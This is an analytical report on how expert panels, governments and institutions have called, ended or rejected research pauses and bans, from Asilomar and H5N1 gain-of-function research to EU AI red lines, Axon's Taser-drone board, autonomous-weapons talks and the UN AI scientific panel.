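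Only the committee itself had voted on the pause, which had no end date or penalty. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine. That is hard to prove because nobody was inspecting laboratories, but it is plausible. Few groups could do the experiments in 1974, most of them knew each other, and an accident would probably have harmed the researchers first. In her study of the episode, Katja Grace also considers the size of the field and the risks of legal liability and future legislation.

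About 150 people, almost all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. One of the few non-scientists recalled in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) that his job was to warn the others how severely society would punish them if a dangerous organism escaped. The lawyers spoke on Wednesday, the third day, about liability, insurance and workplace safety law. The organisers drafted a provisional statement at the end of that day, and the programme allowed three and a half hours the next morning to discuss and adopt it.

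Participants argued over each section, particularly over how to assess the risks, and voted on amendments by a show of hands. The statement they adopted let most of the research resume, with stricter containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous, but advised against a few experiments for the time being. The pause lasted seven months for most of the work it covered.

Only James Watson and Joshua Lederberg, both Nobel laureates, warned that regulating risks nobody could measure in advance might bring the police into laboratories, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). Watson had signed the 1974 letter, agreeing to stop until scientists had discussed the risks, but he objected when the discussion led to regulation. A vote for a pause is therefore poor evidence of what a panel member will accept when it ends, even among people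 who share a profession and a general outlook.

An NIH advisory committee spent more than a year turning the statement into detailed guidelines, which NIH director Donald Fredrickson issued in June 1976. They applied to NIH-funded research, prohibited some experiments and set containment levels for the rest. NIH relaxed them over the following years as the accidents people had feared did not happen. Watson and Lederberg could say that this proved them right, but the rules had also been easy to loosen, which is an argument for starting with strict ones when the risks are unknown.

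Critics usually say that the Asilomar meeting settled laboratory safety and left out almost everything else. According to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, some people had wanted a broader agenda, with public input on the ethics and explicit bans on biological weapons. The guidelines that followed let scientists police themselves under NIH supervision. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking responsibility*, written for the fiftieth anniversary, notes that people cite the meeting as an example of how scientists can avoid both technological risk and public overreaction, but finds its lessons for democracy difficult. That account of the meeting's success treats the public's reaction as a danger to avoid, rather than as part of a democratic decision. Even Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, remembered the conference as confusing as well as exciting.

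The narrow agenda helped the participants finish in four days, as a similar focus on safety later helped the 1997 cloning commission, but the public's questions soon returned. In July 1976, weeks after the guidelines appeared, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some recombinant research at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of residents to review it. The panel accepted the research with extra safeguards, and the city let it resume the following year under its own ordinance. A wider agenda can make agreement harder. Bossu (2025) reports in *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream* that a fiftieth-anniversary conference in 2025 discussed a broad range of technologies and ended without a joint statement.

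### Influenza: advice on publication, then a voluntary pause

In 2011, two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on how the H5N1 bird flu virus might become able to spread between mammals. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts on research that could be misused, whether the journals should publish them. The request came late, and it was awkward because NIH had funded the research, as its director Collins (2012) noted in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*.

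The board thought the findings mattered for public health because nobody had known whether the virus could change in this way. But it feared that the details would help someone make a dangerous virus. In December 2011 it recommended publishing the papers without those details, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*.

The board's advice concerned what to publish. *H5N1*, an online timeline of the dispute, records that influenza researchers themselves announced a pause in the experiments the following month. Thirty-nine of them, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, promised to stop this type of work for sixty days while governments and the public discussed it. Like the 1974 signatories, they were pausing their own research, but they did so during a public dispute, and several of them defended the work in print that same month.

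At a World Health Organization meeting in February, the two teams explained their results and presented unpublished data, and both then revised their papers. The NSABB met again in closed session on 29 and 30 March, heard a classified briefing and considered each paper separately. According to its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted twelve to six to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after corrections, with the six opposed to publishing them at all.

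The majority thought the revised papers did not contain enough information for anyone to misuse in the near future, and that they might help countries monitor the virus and prepare vaccines. It also feared that if the United States withheld useful findings, other governments would stop sharing theirs. The minority thought that Fouchier's paper did contain enough. It also doubted that monitoring systems could make much use of the findings soon, and thought attention to laboratory mutations might distract from those occurring in nature. Part of this disagreement was about facts, namely how much the paper would help someone with bad intentions. On such a question the minority's six votes are useful information for a government, which might sensibly act on a one-in-three chance that the danger is real. (One-third of the votes does not mean a probability of one-third, of course, but it is a reason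 not to treat the risk as negligible.)

Voting on the papers separately also helped. If the board had voted once on both, members who worried only about Fouchier's paper would have had to either hold back the other paper or release his.

In 2011 the board chose a middle option between full publication and none, which was to withhold some details. By March 2012 that option was hard to defend, partly because nobody had found a workable way to give the withheld details only to people who needed them. The board said such a mechanism was urgently needed but raised many legal difficulties. A panel's middle option can therefore fail after it is recommended because no institution can carry it out. A moratorium that ends only when a regulator exists might fail for the same reason.

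All the members agreed that the government needed better rules and should identify dangerous research before it starts, not when a paper is ready to print. The board wanted a detailed analysis of risks and benefits before anyone did the most worrying experiments, and pointed out that no guidelines for such an analysis existed. Taken literally, that would have meant stopping those experiments until someone wrote guidelines, but the board did not recommend a halt.

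On 29 March, the day before the board finished, the government published a new policy for reviewing federally funded research on fifteen dangerous pathogens and toxins, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities* records that the Secretary of Health and Human Services accepted the board's advice in April. Both papers appeared in the next two months.

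The researchers extended their sixty-day pause and declared it over in January 2013, after about a year, but only for countries that had decided on their safety conditions. American laboratories, and foreign ones with American funding, had to wait a few weeks longer until HHS adopted a procedure for reviewing such projects before funding them.

### The funding pauses of 2014 and 2025

The new rules did not settle the dispute. In July 2014, after accidents with dangerous microbes in US government laboratories, a group of scientists called for a halt to experiments that might create new pandemic viruses until the risks had been independently assessed. Other scientists organised to defend the research. That October the White House announced that the government would not fund new projects expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers already doing such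 work to stop voluntarily.

The pause had no end date and was to last until the government had a policy on this research. The White House asked the NSABB and the National Academies to advise on that policy. NIH exempted some projects after researchers complained that the pause covered too much. The government commissioned a risk assessment, the Academies held two public meetings, and the NSABB reported in May 2016. White House guidance followed in January 2017. In December 2017, HHS adopted a framework for extra review of the most dangerous proposals, and NIH lifted the pause the same day.

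The pause lasted more than three years. The board took nineteen months to give its advice, and officials took another nineteen months to end the pause. Elizabeth Blackburn had warned in 2002 that a halt that waits for a regulator could last indefinitely. This one did end, but it lasted much longer than the experts' work required.

President Trump imposed the next pause by executive order on 5 May 2025, without first consulting an expert panel. He ended federal funding in certain foreign countries for what the order calls dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that makes pathogens more harmful, and suspended it elsewhere until his officials had written a new policy. Grantees who broke the rules could lose federal research money for up to five years. The order replaced a broader Biden administration policy that experts had spent years preparing, which was published in 2024 and due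 to take effect the next day. Officials had 120 days to write the new policy but did not publish one in that time. The suspension has no end date, so it continues until the new policy is in place.

Scientists have long disputed which experiments count as gain-of-function research, and the scope of a funding pause depends on the answer. If officials define the category broadly, they may halt useful work on vaccines, but letting each institution decide gives laboratories a strong incentive to classify their projects as something else. The 1974 signatories avoided most of this problem because they named two types of experiment and their readers knew exactly what they meant.

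### The 2025 vote on engineered wildlife

In October 2025, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) voted in Abu Dhabi on a motion on genetically engineered wild species. The draft motion had two rival titles. Scientists are studying such animals, plants and microbes to control pests, fight diseases such as malaria and help endangered species. Campaigners wanted none of them released.

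The IUCN members who voted represented governments and organisations. Many were not experts in genetics, and they were not appointed to weigh evidence. IUCN has more than 1,500 members, including 92 states, over 110 government agencies, more than a thousand national campaign and conservation groups, and 39 Indigenous peoples' organisations, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–15 October 2025* (2025). The vote therefore showed governments how much support the policy had among conservation bodies, not what a panel of specialists thought.

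Pollinis, a French group that campaigns for bees and other pollinators, sponsored the motion. IUCN lists Nature Canada and an organisation of Indigenous peoples from the Amazon basin among the co-sponsors. IUCN's members had already adopted a moratorium on releasing genetically modified organisms in 2004. The sponsors asked the director general to include that older resolution in IUCN's publicity on the subject, which suggests they thought too few people knew about it.

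IUCN's published draft would have let contained laboratory research continue but halted releases until the members' congress formally voted otherwise. It set no end date and no criteria that evidence could meet, so the halt was close to a permanent ban. The congress meets every four years, so it could not normally have lifted the halt before 2029.

Supporters argued that nobody could retrieve an engineered organism after release and that there was no evidence it would be safe. Dana Perls of Friends of the Earth told Grist that the evidence pointed to high risk. Opponents feared losing tools that could help both wildlife and people. In *Innovation Wins* (2025), Revive & Restore, a Californian organisation that funds such research, blamed the motion on a small group of activists against genetic modification. That claim is hard to reconcile with the result of the vote, and more than a hundred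 scientists and policy experts signed a letter supporting a moratorium afterwards, according to Truthdig's *Conservationists Endorse the Age of Synthetic Biology*.

On 15 October, IUCN members approved all five amendments to the motion and then rejected the amended text, according to IUCN's *8th Sitting vote results* (2025), which gives no vote counts. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin described the defeat as narrow. Truthdig put the margin at one vote, as did *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025) from GMWatch, which campaigns against genetic modification, but no official count supports that figure.

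Even if the one-vote margin is accurate, it may not mean one vote out of the whole assembly. In its electronic ballot before the congress, IUCN counted governmental members separately from the other voting members. If the assembly did the same and a motion needs a majority in both groups, a single government could have defeated a motion that most campaign groups supported.

On 14 October, the day before they voted on the moratorium, IUCN members adopted a rival policy for judging each use of synthetic biology case by case. A working group had considered merging the two and decided not to. Truthdig reports the votes in the opposite order, but the Earth Negotiations Bulletin dates the policy vote a day earlier. The order matters because opponents of the moratorium could tell members on the second day that they already had a policy. In a note that IUCN published with the motion, the sponsors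 replied that the policy was only procedural and that a moratorium would add the precaution it lacked.

About 88% of the votes were for the case-by-case policy. If roughly half of the same members then supported the moratorium, at least 38% must have voted for both. Many members evidently did not see the two as alternatives, and thought either that careful assessment should follow a halt or that both were better than nothing. Asking members to choose between the two could not have shown that a large group wanted both.

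Even if IUCN had approved the moratorium, its resolution would not have bound governments, and national regulators would still have decided on each release. In August 2025, for example, the authorities shut down a trial a week after a non-profit organisation released 16,000 genetically modified mosquitoes, as Grist reported. The wider argument has moved to the United Nations convention on biodiversity, where governments still disagreed in August 2026 about whether to set up a new expert group on synthetic biology, according to Down To Earth's *Amid concurrence and disagreement over various issues, SBSTTA28 ends in Nairobi* (2026). They meet again in Armenia on 19 October.

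### Why some pauses end with rules

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Influenza, 2012 | US funding, 2014 | US funding, 2025 | Engineered wildlife, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who called for it? | Eleven scientists on an Academy committee | 39 influenza researchers | The White House, after some scientists had asked for a halt | President Trump | Pollinis and other conservation groups |
| By what procedure? | Published letter | Published letter | Government announcement | Executive order | Vote of IUCN's members, who rejected it |
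| For how long? | Seven months for most of the work | Sixty days planned, about a year in practice | Just over three years, with no fixed term | Until a new policy exists | Until a later congress voted otherwise |
| Who obeyed? | Everyone, by one account | The signatories, with no enforcement | Federal grantees, with exemptions | Federal grantees, under threat of losing funds | Nobody had to |
| What happened meanwhile? | Conference on hazards and containment | New US rules, debate over publication | Risk assessment, public meetings, advisers' report | Officials missed the deadline for a new policy | Not applicable |
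| What ended it? | Conference statement, then NIH guidelines in 1976 | The researchers' declaration, and US rules soon after | New HHS review procedure | Only a new policy can, unless the President revokes the order | It never began |

The 1974 recombinant DNA pause ended quickly, with rules in place, because the people who called for it also wanted to resume the work and organised the conference that made this possible. In 2014 the government imposed the pause and also had the power to write the rules, but was slow to write them. The 1974 case partly supports the 2002 council majority's claim that a halt gives researchers a reason to help design limits, although the researchers in 1974 had stopped voluntarily.

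Expert advice alone is not enough to end a pause. The fetal tissue panel proposed safeguards in 1988, but the funding moratorium continued until President Clinton lifted it in 1993, because the officials who could end it had objections that safeguards did not address. Israel's legislature likewise kept renewing its cloning ban. Both pauses were about whether an activity was acceptable at all, while the recombinant DNA and virus pauses were mainly about safety concerns, which rules on containment or review can at least partly address.

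End dates mattered less than one might expect. The researchers' sixty-day pause in 2012 is the only one in the table with a fixed term, and they extended it. No pause here lapsed on schedule and left the research unregulated, as Francis Fukuyama had feared would happen with the cloning moratorium. But almost none of the pauses had an end date, so these cases can't show how likely that outcome is. The nearest example is the Israeli ban, which had brief gaps that the legislature closed.

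Ending with rules is also a low standard of success for a pause. Another pause followed the influenza rules of 2012 and 2013 within two years, and another followed the 2017 framework in 2025. This is partly because an accident in a virus laboratory could harm people far away, so each new scare leads people to ask again whether any safeguards are enough. The recombinant DNA guidelines lasted better, probably because years of experience without a serious accident left opponents with less evidence of danger.

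Only four of the pauses in the table took effect, and three of those concerned similar virus research. The fetal tissue moratorium and the Israeli law bring the total to six. The recombinant DNA pause differed from most of the others in several ways: it was narrow, voluntary, mainly about safety, and confined to a small field whose members wanted to resume. Six cases are too few to tell which of these differences mattered most. They are also the cases people remember. A pause that scientists proposed and everybody ignored would be much harder to find.

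## How have AI panels handled proposals to ban a use of AI?

The pauses on recombinant DNA and influenza research covered types of experiment, whereas panels on AI have more often considered whether to ban a particular use, such as scoring citizens, putting Tasers on drones or letting a weapon choose its targets. The European Commission's expert group discussed several such uses in 2018 and 2019 and sought a text that its members could jointly accept. The ethics board of Axon, an American company that sells Tasers and body cameras to the police, decided by majority vote. A group of government experts on autonomous weapons could not adopt anything if a single state objected.

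### Red lines in Brussels

The European Commission appointed its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 and asked it for ethics guidelines and then policy recommendations. According to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, 23 of the 52 members came from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, and another three came from lobbying associations, so industry held half the seats. Four members were experts in ethics, and ten came from organisations that work on consumer protection and civil rights.

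One of the ethicists was Thomas Metzinger, the philosopher who later proposed a moratorium on research into conscious AI. He and Urs Bergmann, of the online retailer Zalando, were assigned to draft "red lines", meaning non-negotiable principles. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, Metzinger recalled that these included bans on lethal autonomous weapons, on the scoring of citizens by the state and, in principle, on AI that people could no longer understand or control. He wrote that the group's chairman, formerly of Nokia, gently asked him whether the word "non-negotiable" could be removed. Industry representatives and others who wanted a more positive document then insisted on removing "red lines" as well. By his account, three of the lines were dropped and the rest became "critical concerns".

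AlgorithmWatch confirms that neither expression appears in the final version, which instead discusses tensions between principles and the need to weigh and document trade-offs. The change matters because a government that wanted to score its citizens could list the harms, weigh them against the benefits and proceed, whereas a red line would have ruled out scoring from the start. Metzinger (2019) argued in slides for an event at the European Parliament on 19 March 2019, three weeks before the final version came out, that in some situations no ethically acceptable trade-off exists.

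The final text, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, appeared on 8 April. Its examples of critical concerns include identifying and tracking individuals, AI systems that people mistake for humans, scoring that violates citizens' fundamental rights, and lethal autonomous weapons. Limiting the concern about scoring to systems that violate fundamental rights makes it much weaker than a ban, because such violations are already unlawful in the EU and companies and governments could still argue about which systems commit them.

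Another critic was Christiane Woopen, who by then chaired the Commission's standing ethics group. In 2004 she had been one of the three members of Germany's National Ethics Council who signed none of its positions on cloning. She had complained to the Commission's president that early work on AI ethics seemed to treat mastery of the technology as an end in itself, according to Research Professional News' *Ethicist raises serious concerns about Commission approach to AI* (2019). In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), Häggström shared Metzinger's disappointment and recalled that they had prepared some passages together, none of which survived. That supports Metzinger's account of the drafting, although Häggström was not a neutral observer.

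There are reasonable replies to the charge that industry captured the group. Industry's 26 members out of 52 could not outvote the rest, Bergmann himself came from industry, and by Metzinger's account some who objected to the red lines were from outside industry. The guidelines were voluntary, so calling a principle non-negotiable would not have given it legal force. Extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe* show that Metzinger thought the guidelines were the best in the world on their subject, although he was not proud of them.

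The first of these replies is weaker than it looks, because the group did not need a majority to remove a phrase. It published the guidelines as its joint position, while noting that members did not necessarily agree with every statement, and in such a group a few persistent objectors can get a word taken out. Outsiders could not tell whether five members or forty had wanted to keep the red lines. The group could have made this clear and still published a common text by printing each position with the names of its supporters, as the German council did in 2004.

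### From concerns to prohibitions

The group was firmer in its policy recommendations for legislators, published in late June 2019. Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence* summarised the approach as risk-based governance, with a thorough review of the EU laws that already applied. The group now asked for a ban on mass-scale scoring of individuals with AI. It also opposed unjustified tracking by face, voice or emotion recognition, and wanted any exceptional use to be necessary and proportionate. Members from industry may have found it easier to accept a ban on something that few European companies were selling, or a prohibition may have seemed more appropriate in advice about law.

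The Commission could still ignore this advice. When it published a white paper on AI in February 2020, two of the group's ethicists complained that it had failed to listen to its own experts, according to Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*. The Commission then proposed a law in 2021, and the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 with a list of banned practices. (The Act also created a scientific panel, which mainly advises on general-purpose models.) The four concerns of April 2019 fared very differently:

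| Critical concern in 2019 | Treatment in the AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Scoring of citizens | Banned if it leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to harm in an unrelated context |
| Identifying and tracking people | Police may not use live face recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searching for missing people |
| AI that people mistake for a human | Allowed, but people must generally learn that they are dealing with AI |
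| Lethal autonomous weapons | Outside the Act, which does not apply to military uses |

Social scoring is the clearest case of a proposed ban that was dropped but later adopted in the EU AI Act. The ban is conditional, and an agency can argue that its scores are proportionate. Metzinger also objected to AI that people cannot understand or control, but the Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk instead of banning such AI.

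The legislators also banned practices that were not on the 2019 list of concerns, including scraping face images from the internet to build databases and predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime. Another ban, on recognising emotions at work and in schools, is closer to the group's June recommendations. This doesn't prove that the expert group caused the bans, because members of the European Parliament and civil rights organisations were also pressing for prohibitions. But Parliament and the member states agreed on several red lines five years after the group had dropped the phrase, which weakens the idea that red lines were politically impossible in Europe.

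### Axon's armed drones

Axon's AI ethics board had about a dozen members, including academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. In 2019 it advised the company not to put face recognition on body cameras because the technology was not yet reliable enough, and Axon agreed to hold off. The pause had no end date, and accepting it meant giving up a possible future product. Members later cited the decision as evidence of their influence on the company in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022).

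The next dispute was over Project ION, a Taser that Axon could mount on a drone or robot. The board spent more than a year on it, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a narrow pilot study. AI News quotes the members as explaining that police in the pilot would have used the drone only where it might keep an officer from firing a gun. Four members evidently thought this worth testing, and a Taser is less deadly than a bullet. But that comparison matters only if officers would otherwise have fired, and because a drone doesn't put officers at risk, they may also use it where they would have waited.

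On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed nineteen children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was starting to develop a drone for schools. Fortune (2022) reported that the drones would sit in the ceiling in cases like smoke detectors, and that a trained pilot would fly one remotely after a teacher pressed a panic button. Smith compared them to sprinklers, which stop a fire from becoming a catastrophe or at least limit the damage. He presented the announcement as the start of a public discussion about how to introduce such drones ethically.

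Axon's ethics board had rejected a small police trial and had never considered using Taser-equipped drones in schools. The company was now proposing something much larger than the trial, with cameras streaming live from schools and other possible targets. Nine members resigned on 6 June, writing that there were far less harmful ways to address mass shootings and that Axon had broken its commitment to consult them (Policing Project, *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones*, 2022). Barry Friedman, one of the nine, asked why Axon had been in such a hurry when by its own estimate the drone was a couple of years away. Smith replied that it was unfortunate that members had left before the company could address their technical questions (both statements are in Fronteras Desk, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*). Smith had announced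 the school plan without first putting it to the board, which weakens his complaint.

Eight members had voted against the pilot and nine resigned. If the board had twelve members, as most accounts have it, and all of them voted, at least one person who had been willing to test the drone left too. Such a member could think the police trial acceptable and still refuse to advise a company that announced its decision first. (Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) counts thirteen members, in which case the ninth might simply not have voted.)

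Axon paused the project within days. The vote alone had not led to a pause, but the resignations were national news, and Axon sold to police departments that answer to the public. The pause had no condition for ending it and did not settle the question. The Markup reported that by September 2023 Axon had bought a maker of military drones. The former members published their reasons for opposing the pilot in the Policing Project's report *ION Takeaways* while Axon was still pursuing the idea of drones as weapons. They could inform the public, but they no longer had a formal opportunity to see the company's plans before others did.

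### Autonomous weapons and a single objection

Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons. The treaty's parties held three rounds of informal expert meetings and in 2016 set up a formal group of governmental experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group's members speak for governments, so unlike the Axon board, it advises the same states that sit on it.

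The International Committee of the Red Cross and many governments want a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict and those that target people directly, and restrict the rest. Opponents, including Russia and the United States, do not want binding rules. To let both sides take part, the group's mandate was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (CCW, 2025). An "instrument" could be a treaty or a non-binding declaration.

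The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft, adds the rule that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A state can therefore accept one paragraph provisionally in return for movement on another, but it can also block the whole text over a single paragraph. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, Austria warned that a poor definition adopted just to reach agreement could damage later discussions for decades, while the United States thought the group could have both quality and consensus.

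One state can also hold up the proceedings. In November 2024, Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if they limited what observers could do, so the parties had to hold their annual meeting informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*).

The expert group adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chairman told the United Nations (2026). The report went to the treaty's review conference in Geneva that November, where the same governments had to decide what to do with it, again by consensus. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty, counted ninety-eight states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous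 weapons*). If the conference had decided by a two-thirds vote of the treaty's 128 parties, the proposal would have needed eighty-six votes and would probably have passed, assuming that nearly all the ninety-eight states were parties.

Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that under consensus the text became weaker every few hours. He works for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but the conference's president confirmed that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

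| When | What the draft asked states to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify existing law |
| Friday night | Work on an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
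| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, 3:30 | Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument |

The majority kept conceding because the alternative was to leave with no mandate at all, which would have suited the opponents.

Observers disagreed about how much the majority had saved. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate (ICRC, 2026), and campaigners called the result watered down. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). She had a point, because the experts now have two years to produce the instrument itself, while their previous mandate covered only its elements. They must also recommend whether it should be binding. But acting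 on that recommendation will again need consensus, so Russia or the United States can refuse in 2028, as they did in 2026.

Deciding by consensus also hides how many states agree with the objector. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) named the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding measures. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's report, listed Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement, but also reported that European and NATO countries were willing to accept a new protocol. A government that dislikes a treaty but does not want to be seen blocking one can stay silent while Russia objects, whereas a recorded vote would have made it take a position.

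In 1995, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed by consensus to ban lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. Autonomous weapons are harder to ban by consensus because several military powers have already invested heavily in them.

Supporters of a treaty can also negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did for the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 after failing to get them within it. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to the Red Cross. The Assembly decides by vote, so no single state could stop it from convening talks. However, a treaty binds only the states that join, and Russia, China and the United States have not joined the mine or cluster-munition treaty. Russia couldn't veto a treaty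 negotiated outside the CCW, but it probably wouldn't join one either. Such a treaty may still be worthwhile if wide acceptance of the ban makes the weapons harder to sell or shameful to use.

### Publishing, resigning and leaving

| | European expert group | Axon's ethics board | Autonomous-weapons group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision rule | Joint text | Majority vote | Consensus among states |
| Who could ignore the advice? | The Commission, and later Parliament and the member states | Axon's management | The treaty's parties, any one of which could also block it |
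| What could dissenters do? | Criticise the text in public | Resign and publish their reasons | Object, or negotiate a treaty elsewhere |

The Axon board members who resigned had won the vote and were protesting against the company that had appointed them, whereas Metzinger was protesting against his own group's text. Resignation suits Axon's situation better, because a company sets up an ethics board partly to earn the trust of customers and critics, and the departure of nine of the twelve members showed them that Axon had bypassed its advisers. If Metzinger alone had resigned from the European group, fifty-one members would have remained, and the Commission could have pointed to the breadth of views among them.

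A panel member can resign only once, and the appointing authority chooses the replacement. Protest resignations leave fewer dissenters for later votes, as the 2004 departures from the President's Council on Bioethics did. Threatening to resign might preserve more influence than resigning, but only if the official or company believes the threat, and they will soon stop believing members who object to everything.

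Metzinger stayed in the group and published his criticism, which he could do because the Commission did not require members to defend the guidelines. His criticism appeared in the press the same week as the guidelines. It did not restore the red lines to the text, but he was still a member that June, when the group asked for a ban on mass scoring. Without a record of who argued for what, it is impossible to know whether his staying made a difference.

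## Could the AI bodies of 2026 recommend a pause in frontier development?

The President's Council on Bioethics could recommend a ban, a moratorium or permission. The bodies that advised on frontier AI in 2026, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, had less freedom. The United Nations' scientific panel may describe risks but not prescribe policies. The European Union's scientific panel can warn the European Commission about a particular model. Company staff advise executives, who can stop their own models but not a competitor's. Calls to halt the whole field have come from open letters and statements. A prominent statement from October 2025 would end the halt only when scientists broadly agree that development is safe, and none of these bodies has the job of establishing whether they agree.

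### The United Nations panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has forty members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose their conflicts of interest. More than 2,600 people applied, according to the panel's *FAQ*. The forty took office in February 2026 and elected as co-chairs the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

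Industry has a much smaller share of the seats on the UN's AI panel than it had on the European Commission's expert group in 2018. Four of the panel's forty members had their main job at a large American technology company, according to *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* by Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI.

The resolution asks for one annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", with briefs on particular subjects when the panel thinks them necessary. A recommendation to pause frontier development would be a prescription, so the mandate rules it out. The resolution also confines the panel to non-military matters. In a debate about a general pause, governments would want to know how a halt would affect their armed forces, and the panel could not tell them.

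It is hard to describe a problem without hinting at a remedy. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote that a balanced approach to governance would combine binding laws with codes of ethics, technical standards and voluntary commitments. It also found the existing forums for governments, companies and scientists too piecemeal, and called a permanent forum at the UN a promising option. These are mild recommendations. The panel did not list a moratorium among its instruments, though it could probably have included one, with the arguments for and against, and stayed within its mandate. One chapter of the 2002 cloning report gave the arguments for and against seven policies.

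### A panel without a voting rule

The founding resolution contains no voting rule and no procedure for dissent. Oweke explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. The co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must therefore work out the panel's procedures themselves. In the older panels on climate change and biodiversity, a plenary of all member states sets the procedures and approves the summaries for policymakers.

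During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have a small role in guiding the panel and a larger one in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The resulting panel can publish findings without approval from the UN or its members, which makes it fast. It first met on 3 March 2026 and published its report on 1 July, whereas a climate assessment takes six or seven years. But governments can disown its findings more easily than a summary they have approved sentence by sentence.

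The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete has doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would be roughly three to six times longer by the next annual report, due ten months after the first. Even a panel that publishes every year could be advising on a pause using evidence about systems that companies have already replaced.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate to document disagreements as well as consensus. Its July report represents "a broad consensus among its members", according to the disclaimer, and no member has to endorse every point. The disclaimer does not specify which points some members rejected or how many members did so. The disagreements in the report are often between studies. For example, one study found that employment of young American workers in the jobs most exposed to AI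 had fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, and another found almost no effect in Denmark. This helps a government understand the evidence, but it would not show how the forty members would divide on a pause.

The looser standard is understandable on a panel this large. If each member independently had a 5% chance of objecting strongly to a given sentence, the sentence would draw no strong objection about 42% of the time on a panel of seventeen, and only about 13% of the time on a panel of forty. Real members influence each other, so the true figures would differ, but a strict consensus rule would still remove much of what the panel wanted to publish.

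Before the resolution, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) suggested a procedure with votes and recorded dissent. An expert committee would draft the annual report, and an advisory council could add dissenting opinions in footnotes. The council could amend the text by a two-thirds majority, and would approve the final version by consensus if possible and by two-thirds if necessary. The Initiative justified the two-thirds rule by the breadth of the subject and by the General Assembly's practice of requiring two-thirds for its most important decisions.

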